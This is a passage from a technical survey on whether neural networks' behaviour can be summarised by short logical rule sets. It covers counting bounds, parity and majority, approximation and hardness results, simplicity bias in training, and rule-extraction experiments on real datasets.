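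More data helps only if the vocabulary can describe the exceptions. Suppose the network also accepts any scene with a scratched block, and the background knowledge doesn't mention scratches. These scenes will keep turning up as exceptions to R1, and no rule will compress them, however many queries the investigator makes. The investigator can't tell them from random noise by the compression score alone, but can by repeating the queries, because the network will accept the same scenes every time.

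## Which input-output behaviours have no short rule set?

More queries and better scoring can't help if the network's behaviour has no short description. This can happen even when the vocabulary describes every input perfectly. The simplest case to analyse is a network that takes n bits as input and accepts or rejects them.

### Counting descriptions

A network with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. It can accept or reject each one, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible behaviours, or Boolean functions. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits, and each describes at most one function, so most functions have no description that short if 2^(L+1) is much smaller than 2^(2ⁿ).

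There are 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions of ten binary inputs, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of at most 1,000 bits. Fewer than one function in eight million therefore has such a description, even though listing a function's outputs takes only 1,024 bits. The argument works for any description language, as long as the language is fixed before the function is chosen.

Call a rule plain if each of its conditions requires one particular bit to be 1 or to be 0. A plain rule over ten bits can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rule bodies. These give fewer than 2⁹⁶⁸ sets of at most 90 rules. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions from ten bits to one bit, so almost all of them need more than 90 plain rules.

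Complexity theorists call a set of plain rules a DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, quote a theorem of Korshunov and Kuznetsov on the size of these formulas. As n grows, the smallest rule set for a random function of n inputs typically has about K · 2ⁿ/(log n · log log n) rules, where K is between 1 and 1.54 and the logarithms are to base 2.

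Training doesn't produce functions at random, so trained networks may rarely compute the ones that have no short rule set. The counting argument also gives no example of such a function, but two familiar functions have no short set of plain rules.

### Parity and majority

The parity function accepts an input if an odd number of its bits are 1. If a plain rule for the parity of ten bits ignores one of them, flipping that bit changes the parity of an input but not whether the rule covers it. The rule therefore covers some inputs that parity rejects. A rule without errors must mention all ten bits, so it covers only one input. Parity accepts 512 of the 1,024 inputs, so it needs 512 rules with ten conditions each.

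No function of ten bits needs more than 512 rules. The inputs form 512 pairs whose members differ only in the first bit, and one rule is enough for each pair. If the function accepts both inputs, the rule ignores the first bit, and if it accepts only one, the rule mentions all ten bits. Blais and Tan credit both this limit and the result that some function reaches it to Oleg Lupanov, who published them in 1961.

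Progol cannot find a short rule set for parity in this vocabulary, even if the user allows errors. Any rule that ignores at least one bit covers equal numbers of accepted and rejected inputs, so its score is minus the number of its conditions. A rule that mentions every bit scores 1 − 10 = −9. If the investigator queries all 1,024 inputs, Progol finds no compression from any seed and stores the 512 accepted inputs as facts.

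The majority function, which accepts an input if more than half of its bits are 1, has no short rule set. With 11 bits, it accepts inputs with at least six 1s, and 462 inputs have exactly six. An error-free rule that covers one of these 462 inputs must require all six of its 1s. If it left one out, it would also cover the input with that bit changed to 0, which has only five 1s. No rule can therefore cover two of the 462 inputs, so majority needs at least 462 rules, each with at least six conditions. One rule for each choice of six bits, requiring all six to be 1, is enough.

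A single artificial neuron can compute the same function by giving each of the 11 bits a weight of 1 and accepting if their sum is at least six. With 21 bits, the neuron needs only ten more weights and a threshold of 11, but the number of plain rules rises to 352,716.

Majority is a monotone function, which means that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection. According to Blais and Tan, Willard Quine proved in 1954 that no monotone function needs more rules than majority.

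### Adding words to the vocabulary

Both functions become short if the background knowledge includes a predicate count(X,N), which is true when N of the bits in X are 1:

accept(X) ← count(X,N), odd(N)

accept(X) ← count(X,N), at_least(N,6)

The first rule computes parity and the second computes majority. Recursion also makes parity short. In Prolog, [H|T] is a list with first element H and remainder T. If xor(H,Q,P) means that P is 1 when exactly one of H and Q is 1, then two clauses are enough:

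parity([],0)

parity([H|T],P) ← parity(T,Q), xor(H,Q,P)

These clauses have four literals between them, plus four facts to define xor, and they work for lists of any length.

Muggleton tested Progol on the parity of four bits in 1995. Expressing parity with rules that test only individual bits takes eight rules of four conditions each. Progol learned a single clause in 1.2 seconds from 16 positive and 16 negative examples, with 11 clauses of background knowledge. The published results don't include the clause, but the background knowledge must have supplied more than the values of the bits. If it included xor, for instance, one clause could combine the first two bits, then the last two, then the two results.

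Vocabulary also affects how people measure complexity. An M-of-N rule requires at least M of N conditions to hold, so majority on 11 bits is a 6-of-11 rule. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses such rules to describe networks, but measures each one by the length of its plain equivalent, which is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. A 6-of-11 rule then has a complexity of 6 · 462 = 2,772, the highest of any M-of-N rule with 11 conditions. Most readers would find "at least six of these eleven" much easier to understand than a rule of that length.

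One might hope that some neutral measure of length would make the choice of vocabulary unimportant. The invariance theorem, a basic result about the lengths of programs, goes part of the way. Let L_A(f) and L_B(f) be the lengths of the shortest descriptions of a function f in languages A and B. Suppose someone can write an interpreter for B in language A, and the interpreter has length c. Putting it in front of the shortest description in B gives a description in A, so

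L_A(f) ≤ L_B(f) + c

for every f. If there is also an interpreter in the other direction, the two lengths never differ by more than a constant that doesn't depend on f.

Plain rules can't express an interpreter, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the gap between plain rules and counting rules keeps growing with the number of bits. The theorem does apply to Prolog with and without `count`. The constant here is small, because three short clauses define `count`:

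count([],0)

count([0|T],N) ← count(T,N)

count([1|T],N+1) ← count(T,N)

For other predicates the constant is much larger than the summary. R1, the rule that accepts a red block on a blue one, has five literals in the vocabulary of blocks. A network that computes R1 receives pixels, and a description in terms of pixels would have to include a program that finds blocks and identifies their colours. That program might well be another neural network with millions of parameters. A constant this large hardly matters when comparing descriptions of billions of bits, but it makes the theorem useless for deciding whether five literals is short.

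A user could define a predicate that runs the network and reports its output. The rule "accept if the network accepts" would then have one condition and perfect fidelity, but the background knowledge would contain the whole description. To guard against milder versions of this, the user can fix the vocabulary before seeing any outputs, or count the definitions of predicates added later as part of the rule set's length. The counting argument still applies to the enlarged vocabulary, so adding predicates shortens the descriptions of some functions but leaves almost all of them long.

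### Settling for approximate rules

A rule set can summarise a function with some errors. It ε-approximates the function if it gives the wrong output on at most a fraction ε of all possible inputs, so its fidelity on random inputs is at least 1 − ε.

A crude way to approximate majority on 11 bits is to take the majority of only the first few. The rule set gets smaller, and the fidelity falls gradually:

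| Bits used | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 462 | 6 | 100% |
| 9 | 126 | 5 | 88% |
| 7 | 35 | 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% |

Random inputs are a hard test here because the bits split six to five in 45% of them. The same rule sets would do much better on inputs where a large majority of the bits agree.

*Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) proves that, for any fixed ε between 0 and ½, 2^O(√n) rules are enough to compute the majority of n bits correctly on all but a fraction ε of inputs. This is the best possible bound, apart from the constant in the exponent. Computing majority exactly takes roughly 2ⁿ/√n rules, so allowing errors reduces the exponent from about n to a multiple of √n.

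A random construction shows how such a large saving is possible. It uses about 2^√n rules, each of which requires √n randomly chosen bits to be 1. In a typical random input, the share of 1s is within about 1/√n of one half. For large n, each rule is about 55 times as likely to cover an input whose share is 1/√n above one half as one whose share is 1/√n below. Nearly all inputs of the first kind therefore satisfy at least one rule, while most of the second kind satisfy none. Longer rules reduce the errors, which are mainly on nearly tied inputs.

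Not every monotone function has such a good approximation. O'Donnell and Wimmer also constructed one for which even 99% fidelity requires 2^Ω(n/log n) rules, nearly as many as an exact description. On an average input to this function, only about log n of the n bits would change the output if flipped. A network can therefore be insensitive to most single-bit changes and still have no short set of plain rules that describes it, even approximately.

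Parity also becomes easier to approximate, though less so. For ten bits and a fidelity of 75%, a construction by Blais and Tan splits the bits into two halves of five and accepts an input if either half has an even number of 1s. If the total is odd, exactly one half is even, so the rules correctly accept. If the total is even, the halves are both even or both odd, and the rules wrongly accept when both are even. Each half has 16 even patterns, so the description takes 32 rules with five conditions each, compared with 512 rules of ten.

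Progol still wouldn't find these rules, because each one covers 16 accepted inputs and 16 rejected ones and so scores 16 − 16 − 5 = −5. The rules do better together because their errors overlap. Two rules cover each wrongly accepted input, but only one covers each correctly accepted input. A learner that scores whole rule sets could therefore choose them over an empty set. On all 1,024 inputs, the 32 rules total 448 (192 literals plus 256 errors), while an empty set totals 512, all of them errors.

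For parity of n bits with error rate ε, the construction uses 2^((1−2ε)n) rules with (1−2ε)n conditions each. At 75% fidelity, parity of 40 bits would take about a million rules, which is still too many for a person to read, though far fewer than the 550 billion needed for an exact description.

Blais and Tan also prove that the rules can't be any shorter. The proof uses a function's total influence, which is the average number of bits that would change the output if flipped. For parity on n bits, it is n, because every flip changes the output. Changing the outputs on a share ε of the inputs lowers the total influence by at most 2εn, so any approximation of parity has a total influence of at least (1−2ε)n. Kazuyuki Amano showed that a rule set's total influence is at most the number of conditions in its longest rule. For ten bits and 90% fidelity, the longest rule must therefore have at least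 eight conditions.

For arbitrary functions, approximation helps much less. Blais and Tan show that O(2ⁿ/log n) rules can approximate any function to a fixed accuracy, and that almost every function needs Ω(2ⁿ/n). The lower bound comes from counting bits. A random function of 20 bits has about a million outputs, so it takes about a million bits to describe. If a rule set gets 90% of the outputs right, correcting its errors takes at most 47% of that many bits. The rules must encode the other 53%, or about 557,000 bits, and each rule over 20 bits can encode at most about 33. The rule set therefore needs, on average, at least 16,800 rules.

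Parity is the hardest function to describe exactly, but it is exponentially easier to approximate than almost every other function. An investigator who finds that a network has no short exact description can't infer from this how large an approximate one would be.

Discarding rules with many conditions loses little fidelity on random inputs, because each rule covers so few of them. Blais and Tan use this standard argument. A rule with 14 conditions covers one input in 16,384, so removing 100 such rules lowers fidelity by at most about 0.6 percentage points. If no rule in a set has more than w conditions, then (w log(1/ε))^O(w) rules are enough to approximate the set with error ε, however many rules it had and however many bits the network reads. Lovett and Zhang (2018), in *DNF sparsification beyond sunflowers*, attribute this result to Gopalan, Meka and Reingold.

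All these bounds assume that every input is equally likely. A 14-bit pattern that almost never occurs in random inputs may be common in the inputs a network receives, and then its rule is worth keeping.

### Finding a short rule set that exists

Even when a network has a short rule set, finding it can take far too long. Many results showing that a problem is hard compare it with satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A method is called fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for satisfiability and for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

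*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) reports a 1996 result by Mostefa Golea that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, as is learning them directly from data. Finding a minimal rule set for a network must be hard, because a program that always found one could be used to solve satisfiability. For any formula, we can build a network that accepts exactly the assignments that make the formula true. If there are none, the network rejects everything and its shortest rule set is empty.

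Checking a rule set can be as hard as finding one. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to check whether rules that have already been extracted hold for every input. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, this problem is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample shows that a rule fails, but there is no known quick way to confirm that none exists.

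The proof encodes a formula as a network. Each clause of the formula gets a unit that reaches 1 only if the clause is true, and the output reaches 1 only if all of these units do. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can't be true. Wurm shows that checking M-of-N rules is also co-NP-complete, so allowing these more expressive rules doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

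Estimating fidelity is much easier than proving it perfect. If a rule set disagrees with the network on 0.3% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. But no sample of a realistic size would find a single exception among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

Explaining just one output is still difficult. One kind of explanation is a set of features that, if changed, would probably change the output. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find such a set for a neural network without including unnecessary features.

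Rules with variables, like R1, are harder still. In *On the Complexity of Some Inductive Logic Programming Problems*, Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello (1999) study the problem of deciding whether there is a single clause with at most k literals that subsumes every positive example and no negative one. In the block world, each example would be a clause with a scene's facts as its body. They prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above NP. For an NP problem, a correct solution can be checked quickly. Here, a learner that guesses the right clause must still confirm that no substitution makes it fit a negative example, and the number of substitutions can be enormous.

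For plain rules, the difficult part is choosing the set. *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity* (2011) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest group of voting rules that fits a set of examples, even if a monotone rule set produced the labels. According to the paper, Kearns and colleagues proved a similar theorem for ordinary rule sets in 1987.

Learning from counterexamples doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2011) studies a learner that proposes a rule set and is either told that it is correct or given an input on which it is wrong. The paper gives an algorithm that needs 2^Õ(√n) time and queries, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and shows that this is optimal. Unlike this learner, an investigator with a network can also run the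 network on any input they choose. But they can't easily confirm that a rule set is correct, because Wurm showed that checking one exactly is hard.

These results describe the worst case, which the search for one short rule usually avoids. In the theorem of Gottlob and colleagues, the limit k can grow with the examples, but an investigator who wants readable rules will keep it small. If the bottom clause has 100 body literals, there are about four million ways to choose at most four of them, few enough for a computer to check one by one, and about 19 trillion ways to choose at most ten.

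Finding the smallest set of rules is hard even when the length of each rule is limited. Progol's covering loop avoids this search by adding one rule at a time, so it can return three rules when two would be enough.

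## Do trained networks learn behaviours simple enough for short rules?

Almost every Boolean function lacks a short rule set, but this counting argument may matter little for real networks if training strongly favours simple functions. There is good evidence that training favours simple functions, but a function can be simple in one sense and still need a long list of rules.

### The bias towards simple functions

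In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven bits as input and output one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits fully describes the function a network computes, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings. The researchers took an untrained network with ten layers of 40 units, set its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded which function it computed each time.

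They measured a function's complexity by how well its output string compresses. Their measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, reads the string from left to right and counts how often a new pattern appears. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a string of coin flips scores high. If K(f) is the complexity of a function f, the probability that random weights produce f is at most about

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

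where a and b are constants. For ordinary initial weights, a is about 1, so each extra bit of complexity halves the bound. The number of functions with complexity K grows at about the same rate, as 2^K. The two effects roughly cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. A function chosen uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ would almost certainly be complex.

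The bias has to be very strong to have this effect. When the researchers drew the weights from a distribution eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there are so many complex functions that the network was exponentially more likely to compute one of them than a simple one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with ordinary weights did much better than the one with wide weights. Over 1,000 random starts, the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the wide-weight network usually learned something more complex. Both did badly on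 very complex targets.

The bias towards simple functions gives reason to hope for short descriptions only when the task is simple. As the training set grows, the functions that fit it well are increasingly about as complex as the target function. A network that has learned a complicated task well will therefore usually compute a complicated function, despite the bias.

### Simple functions with long rule sets

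A short rule set is a compressed description of a function's outputs, so any function that has one is simple. However, some simple functions need many rules. Parity of n bits, for example, needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ plain rules, even though a few lines of code can print its output string for any n. The code can build the string by taking the one for n − 1 bits and appending a copy with every bit flipped.

Networks also have trouble learning parity, so perhaps the simple functions they do learn tend to have short rules. Mingard (2025) tests this in a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, using a network in which each hidden unit is a rule. Each weight into a hidden unit is 1 if the rule requires that bit to be 1, −1 if it requires a 0, and 0 if it ignores the bit. The unit's bias is one minus the number of 1s the rule requires, so its total input is 1 when every condition holds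 and at most 0 otherwise. The output unit accepts if any hidden unit is on or, in a negated version, if none is. The number of nonzero weights in the first layer equals the number of conditions in the rule set.

There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four input bits, and 100 million random settings of a network's weights produced all but 631 of them. Functions with short rule sets generally appeared far more often than those with long ones. Parity functions were rarer than other functions with equally long rule sets.

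Mingard also trained networks of this kind on seven bits, using random sampling instead of gradient descent. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, here penalises long rule sets directly. It multiplies the probability of ending up with f by about e^(−λK), where K is now the number of conditions in the shortest rule set for f and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.01, every hundred extra conditions make a function about 2.7 times less likely, on top of the existing bias. When the target was the parity of four of the seven bits, the network with weight decay found the shortest possible rule set, which has eight rules of four conditions each. Without weight decay, networks trained on the parity of six or seven bits never did better than chance, and for seven bits, more training data made them worse.

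Every hidden unit in this network is a rule by design, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The network's bias also depends on its width, unlike that of standard networks. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, used ordinary gradient methods, though still on a restricted kind of network. The targets were sets of plain rules in which each input bit appears at most once. Training converged to compact networks whose hidden units matched the rules, even though many other networks would have fitted the data perfectly.

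This correspondence between units and rules may not hold as rule sets grow. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes networks trained on different numbers of plain rules. With few rules, nearly all the hidden units that pushed towards acceptance had a negative bias, which kept each unit off until enough of its inputs were on. Starting at about 15 to 20 rules, more and more of these units had a positive bias, even in larger networks that were still accurate. A rule set can still describe how such a network behaves, but the network is less likely to contain a unit for each rule.

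Networks can also have short rule sets for the less interesting reason that they give nearly every input the same output. If a network accepts only five inputs, for example, five rules are enough to describe it. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, showed that untrained networks tend to give such uniform outputs, and that adding layers of ReLU units strengthens the tendency.

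### Sensitivity in transformers

The sensitivity of a function on a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped. Its average over all inputs is the total influence that appeared in the lower bounds for parity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues found in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) that transformers learn functions of low sensitivity more easily. They do well on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits, and struggle with parity. This helps rule learners, because a function that depends on four bits out of a thousand needs at most eight plain rules.

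Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, explain part of this bias. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so flipping one of N bits usually changes the result by only about 1/N. A later step, layer normalisation, can amplify small changes, but few settings of the weights amplify them enough to matter. Take a transformer with L layers that stores D numbers for each position. The researchers prove that with random weights, once N is large enough, it almost surely has at least

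N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of length N with sensitivity zero. Random weights therefore almost surely fail to compute any function with fewer such inputs, at least on long inputs. Parity has none. In their experiments the bias persisted after training, and transformers trained on parity did not reach the right sensitivities.

However, low sensitivity and short rules are different things, as four functions of 11 bits show.

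| Function | Average sensitivity | Plain rules needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of all 11 bits | 2.7 | 462 |
| Parity of four of the bits | 4 | 8 |
| Parity of all 11 bits | 11 | 1,024 |

Low sensitivity is a poor guide to whether a function has short rules. Majority is less sensitive than the parity of four bits but needs 58 times as many rules. Kövér and colleagues' theorem, which concerns very long inputs, excludes even "accept if the first bit is 1", which has the shortest rule of all. Flipping the first bit always changes the output, so no input has sensitivity zero. The theorem doesn't exclude majority, because flipping one bit of an input with a large majority changes nothing. In experiments, transformers learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths, and they also learned majority reliably.

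### From low sensitivity to few inputs

In 1998 the mathematician Ehud Friedgut proved a theorem that does connect low sensitivity to rules. If a Boolean function has average sensitivity I, then for any ε some other function agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs and depends on at most

k = 2^(C·I/ε)

bits, where C is a constant. The total number of input bits doesn't appear in the formula. A network could read a million bits, and if its average sensitivity were low enough, a function of relatively few bits would describe it well.

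The proof of Friedgut's theorem uses the influence of each bit, which is the share of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the output. These influences add up to I, so only a limited number of them can exceed any given threshold. The proof keeps the bits above the threshold and ignores the rest. The difficult part is showing that the ignored bits, each with a tiny influence, have little effect on the output together.

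If C were 1, the bound for a function with an average sensitivity of 1 would be 1,024 bits at 90% fidelity. Either doubling the sensitivity or requiring 95% fidelity would raise it to about a million bits. A function of k bits can need 2ᵏ⁻¹ plain rules, so the resulting bound on the number of rules is doubly exponential in I/ε.

Friedgut's theorem leads to short rules only when the average sensitivity, k, is small. For majority, k grows in proportion to √n, so for large n the theorem's bound exceeds n and is useless. The bound is also useless for O'Donnell and Wimmer's function, which has an average sensitivity of about log n but no short approximate rule set.

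Still, the theorem suggests estimating each bit's influence by flipping it in a random sample of inputs, then giving the rule learner only the influential bits. If there are six, a function of those bits needs at most 32 plain rules. The investigator would still have to check the rules' fidelity to the network, preferably on realistic inputs, since the theorem treats all inputs as equally likely.

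Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that maximum sensitivity over all inputs is polynomially related to certificate complexity, which is the number of bits one may have to fix to guarantee the output. An error-free plain rule fixes bits to guarantee acceptance. So if no input has more than s sensitive bits, every accepted input has an error-free plain rule whose length is at most some fixed power of s. This is encouraging for Progol's search for a single rule, but it doesn't limit the number of rules needed. For example, majority on 11 bits needs 462 rules, although its maximum sensitivity is only six.

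### Small errors without a pattern

Even when a network has learned a simple task, its weights may not implement the simple solution cleanly. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Running a network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but with lists of four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that takes about 16.8 million runs. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to write a much shorter proof.

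This partly worked. Proofs that used more understanding of the network took less computation, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what the researchers call "compounding structureless errors". The weights were close to a pattern the researchers could explain, but differed from it by many small amounts that followed no pattern.

As a simplified example of why such errors matter, suppose the correct answer beats its nearest rival by 0.5, and 100 small errors of 0.01 each could add to or subtract from this lead. If their signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and usually total around 0.1. But checking every sign would make the proof long, so a short proof must allow for the worst case, in which the errors subtract 1 from the lead and the network gives the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace such worst-case guarantees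 with estimates for typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of how a network works.

The networks' behaviour may still have a short description. "Output the largest number" is very short, and a random sample could show that it has high fidelity. The experiment shows how hard it can be to prove this from the weights. But the same small errors could also create exceptions by changing the output where the correct answer leads by only 0.05, and they will do so on scattered inputs that no short rule describes.

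### A few rules and a long tail

If a network's behaviour consists of one main tendency and many rare exceptions, very few rules are enough for high fidelity, and further rules raise it slowly. Suppose one rule agrees with a network on 90% of inputs, and the other 10% is made up of 1,000 different exceptions that each need their own rule. Suppose also that the nth most common exception is 1/n as frequent as the most common one.

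| Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 11 | 93.9% |
| 101 | 96.9% |
| 1,001 | 100% |

After the first rule, each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only three or four points. Progol would leave out most of the tail, because a four-condition rule for the hundredth exception would not compress the data without about 30,000 queries.

There are reasons to expect trained networks to follow simple rules with some exceptions. Mingard's thesis describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a simple, roughly linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's performance early in training, and that the network learns more complex features later. Networks can also memorise labels that fit no pattern, and each memorised label may be an exception to a short rule. For example, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy on 1,000 images of handwritten digits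 after corrupting half of the labels.

Measurements on real networks show a similar trade-off. *RuleMatrix* (2018) describes rule lists learned from the outputs of a network with four hidden layers, using samples from a quarter to eight times the size of the training set. Fidelity generally rose with more samples, but the rule lists also became much more complex. In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020), fidelity generally rose as the depth of the extracted decision trees increased from one to five, but on some datasets it rose so little that a very simple tree was almost as good.

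*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) provides the clearest numbers. Its method uses a network's weights to produce a rule set that agrees with the network on every possible input. Lal and Mithal applied it to networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, trained on four standard datasets. They sorted the rules by how many training cases each covered, and measured fidelity on test cases as they added rules in that order. Fidelity rose steeply and then flattened, most sharply for Adult Income, where the task is to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The table compares the complete rule sets with subsets containing only the rules that cover at least one training case.

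| Dataset | Rules in the complete set | Rules in the smaller set | Fidelity of the smaller set | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For Adult Income, 4% of the rules give 99.2% fidelity, and the other 12,249 rules account for the last 0.8 points. For Cars, however, removing only 19 of the 182 rules lowers fidelity by 5.5 points, so it has no large set of nearly useless rules to discard.

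Even 553 rules are far too many for most people to read, but the method probably makes the sets much longer than they need to be. A rule can use a feature only if it also specifies every feature before it in a fixed order. In Adult Income, a rule that depended only on the last of the nine features would have to be written 54,432 times, once for each combination of the other eight features' values. The curve therefore shows how fidelity grows with the number of rules this method finds, not the highest fidelity possible with that many rules.

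The choice of inputs also affects the curve. Adult Income has 108,864 possible combinations of features, but the training data contain only 1,793 distinct people with high incomes. Most of the 12,802 rules cover combinations that never occur in the training data. These rules add almost nothing to fidelity on ordinary test cases, but would matter more if an investigator queried random combinations.

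A rule set can also match a network closely overall but describe its mistakes poorly. On Nursery, the network is wrong on only 1.2% of the test cases, but these cases account for more than a third of the disagreements between the network and the smaller rule set. Lal and Mithal argue that methods that learn from a network's outputs are badly suited to explaining its errors because they rely on the training data, but their own results are mixed. On Cars, a decision tree from a simplified version of TREPAN matched 38.5% of the network's errors, against 53.8% for the smaller rule set. On Nursery, the tree matched 87.5% and the rules 53.1%. These percentages are consistent with only 13 errors in the Cars test set and 32 in Nursery, so they are rough estimates.

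## What has rule induction recovered from trained networks?

Most experiments that apply ILP to neural networks use small tasks that the researchers built from a short rule. On these tasks, the learners have usually recovered something close to that rule. On real data, such as molecules and photographs, they have mostly produced local explanations, which describe the network's behaviour around one input. The experiments below used Aleph and several other logical learners, but not Progol.

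### Trying every input

If a network has only a few binary inputs, an investigator can run it on every combination of them and write one rule for each combination it accepts. The resulting list matches the network's behaviour exactly, but it is long. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* (2005), Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler asked when such a list has a unique shortest equivalent.

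Rules without negation can always describe a monotone network exactly. Lehmann and colleagues' algorithm goes through the input combinations, starting with those that have the fewest inputs on. When the network accepts a combination that no existing rule covers, the algorithm adds a rule that requires those inputs to be on. They prove that the result is the unique smallest set of negation-free rules that matches the network on every combination. This set can still be large. For a network that computes the majority of 11 bits, the algorithm would return 462 rules.

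Other networks need negated conditions, and then two equally short rule sets can describe the same behaviour. In one example with inputs p, q and r, the network accepts if p and r are both on or both off, and also if q and r are on and p is off. A third rule can cover this last case by requiring either q on and p off, or q and r both on. Both versions fit the network's behaviour equally well, but they would give a reader different ideas about which inputs matter together.

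With negation, Lehmann and colleagues found no way to guarantee a shortest set except exhaustive search, so they also tried a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the rule that corrects the most remaining combinations. In an example with four inputs, one run gave five rules with 14 conditions and another gave six rules with 17. The runs differed only in how they broke ties.

Trying every combination of input values takes about a million runs for a network with 20 inputs, and about 10¹⁵ for one with 50. Lehmann and colleagues' examples have two to four inputs, and none involves a trained network. They built one network by hand from four rules, and their method returned the same four rules.

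### A simulated driver

In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to decide whether a car should stop or go at a traffic light. Its four inputs were the distance to the light, up to 100 metres, and one input for each colour of light. They generated 45,000 training examples from three rules: the car should stop at a red light less than 60 metres away, stop at an amber light between 10 and 80 metres away, and go at a green light. They then added 2% noise to the labels. The trained network was 99% accurate.

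The researchers then ran the network at every metre from 0 to 100 for each colour, which took 303 queries. They kept only the two ends of each colour's range and the pairs of neighbouring distances where the output changed. The 12 remaining examples determine all 303 outputs because the output changes nowhere else. They also include some of the network's mistakes. At an amber light, it stopped from 9 to 78 metres, but it should not have stopped at 9 metres and should have stopped at 79.

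The rule learner, CNPInduce, runs an interpreter backwards to find programs that would produce the examples. It couldn't handle all five inputs and outputs at once, so the researchers kept only the four examples for red lights and removed the amber and green inputs. The first program it found outputs "stop" at a red light if the distance is below 60 metres and "go" otherwise, which matches the network at all 101 distances for red. The researchers don't report a program for the other two colours or a fidelity figure for the whole network.

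Their English translation of the program swaps the outputs, so the car goes when it is close to a red light and stops when it is far away. Anyone who read only the translation would think the network was dangerous.

Paçacı and colleagues found no program for networks with less than 90% accuracy. This is probably because a less accurate network changes its output in more places, which produces more examples and requires a longer program. The noise in the training labels did no harm because the network had smoothed it out, and CNPInduce received only the network's outputs.

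### One molecule at a time

In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019) studied networks that take logical features as inputs. A feature might be true of a molecule if it contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. They used parts of Aleph, which Ashwin Srinivasan wrote, to generate such features at random from the bottom clauses of training molecules. They then trained networks with between 200 and 7,100 of these features as inputs, using seven datasets on mutations, cancer, toxicity and drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

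To explain the network's output for one molecule, the method starts with a list of all features that are true of the molecule, which serves as a bottom clause. It then searches subsets of this list, separately from Aleph's own search, for a rule that agrees with the network on the molecule's neighbours. These are training molecules that differ from it in at most five features or, in a second test, at most ten. The table gives averages for both tests.

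| Dataset | Neighbours (5 / 10) | Features in the rule (5 / 10) | Local fidelity (5 / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 5 / 20 | 1 / 2 | 99% / 96% |
| Cancer | 3 / 27 | 1 / 3 | 99% / 92% |
| Toxicity (DssTox) | 19 / 83 | 3 / 4 | 87% / 85% |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 9 / 23 | 2 / 2 | 98% / 97% |
| Alzheimer's, choline | 14 / 53 | 2 / 3 | 89% / 83% |
| Alzheimer's, scopolamine | 8 / 26 | 2 / 2 | 89% / 86% |
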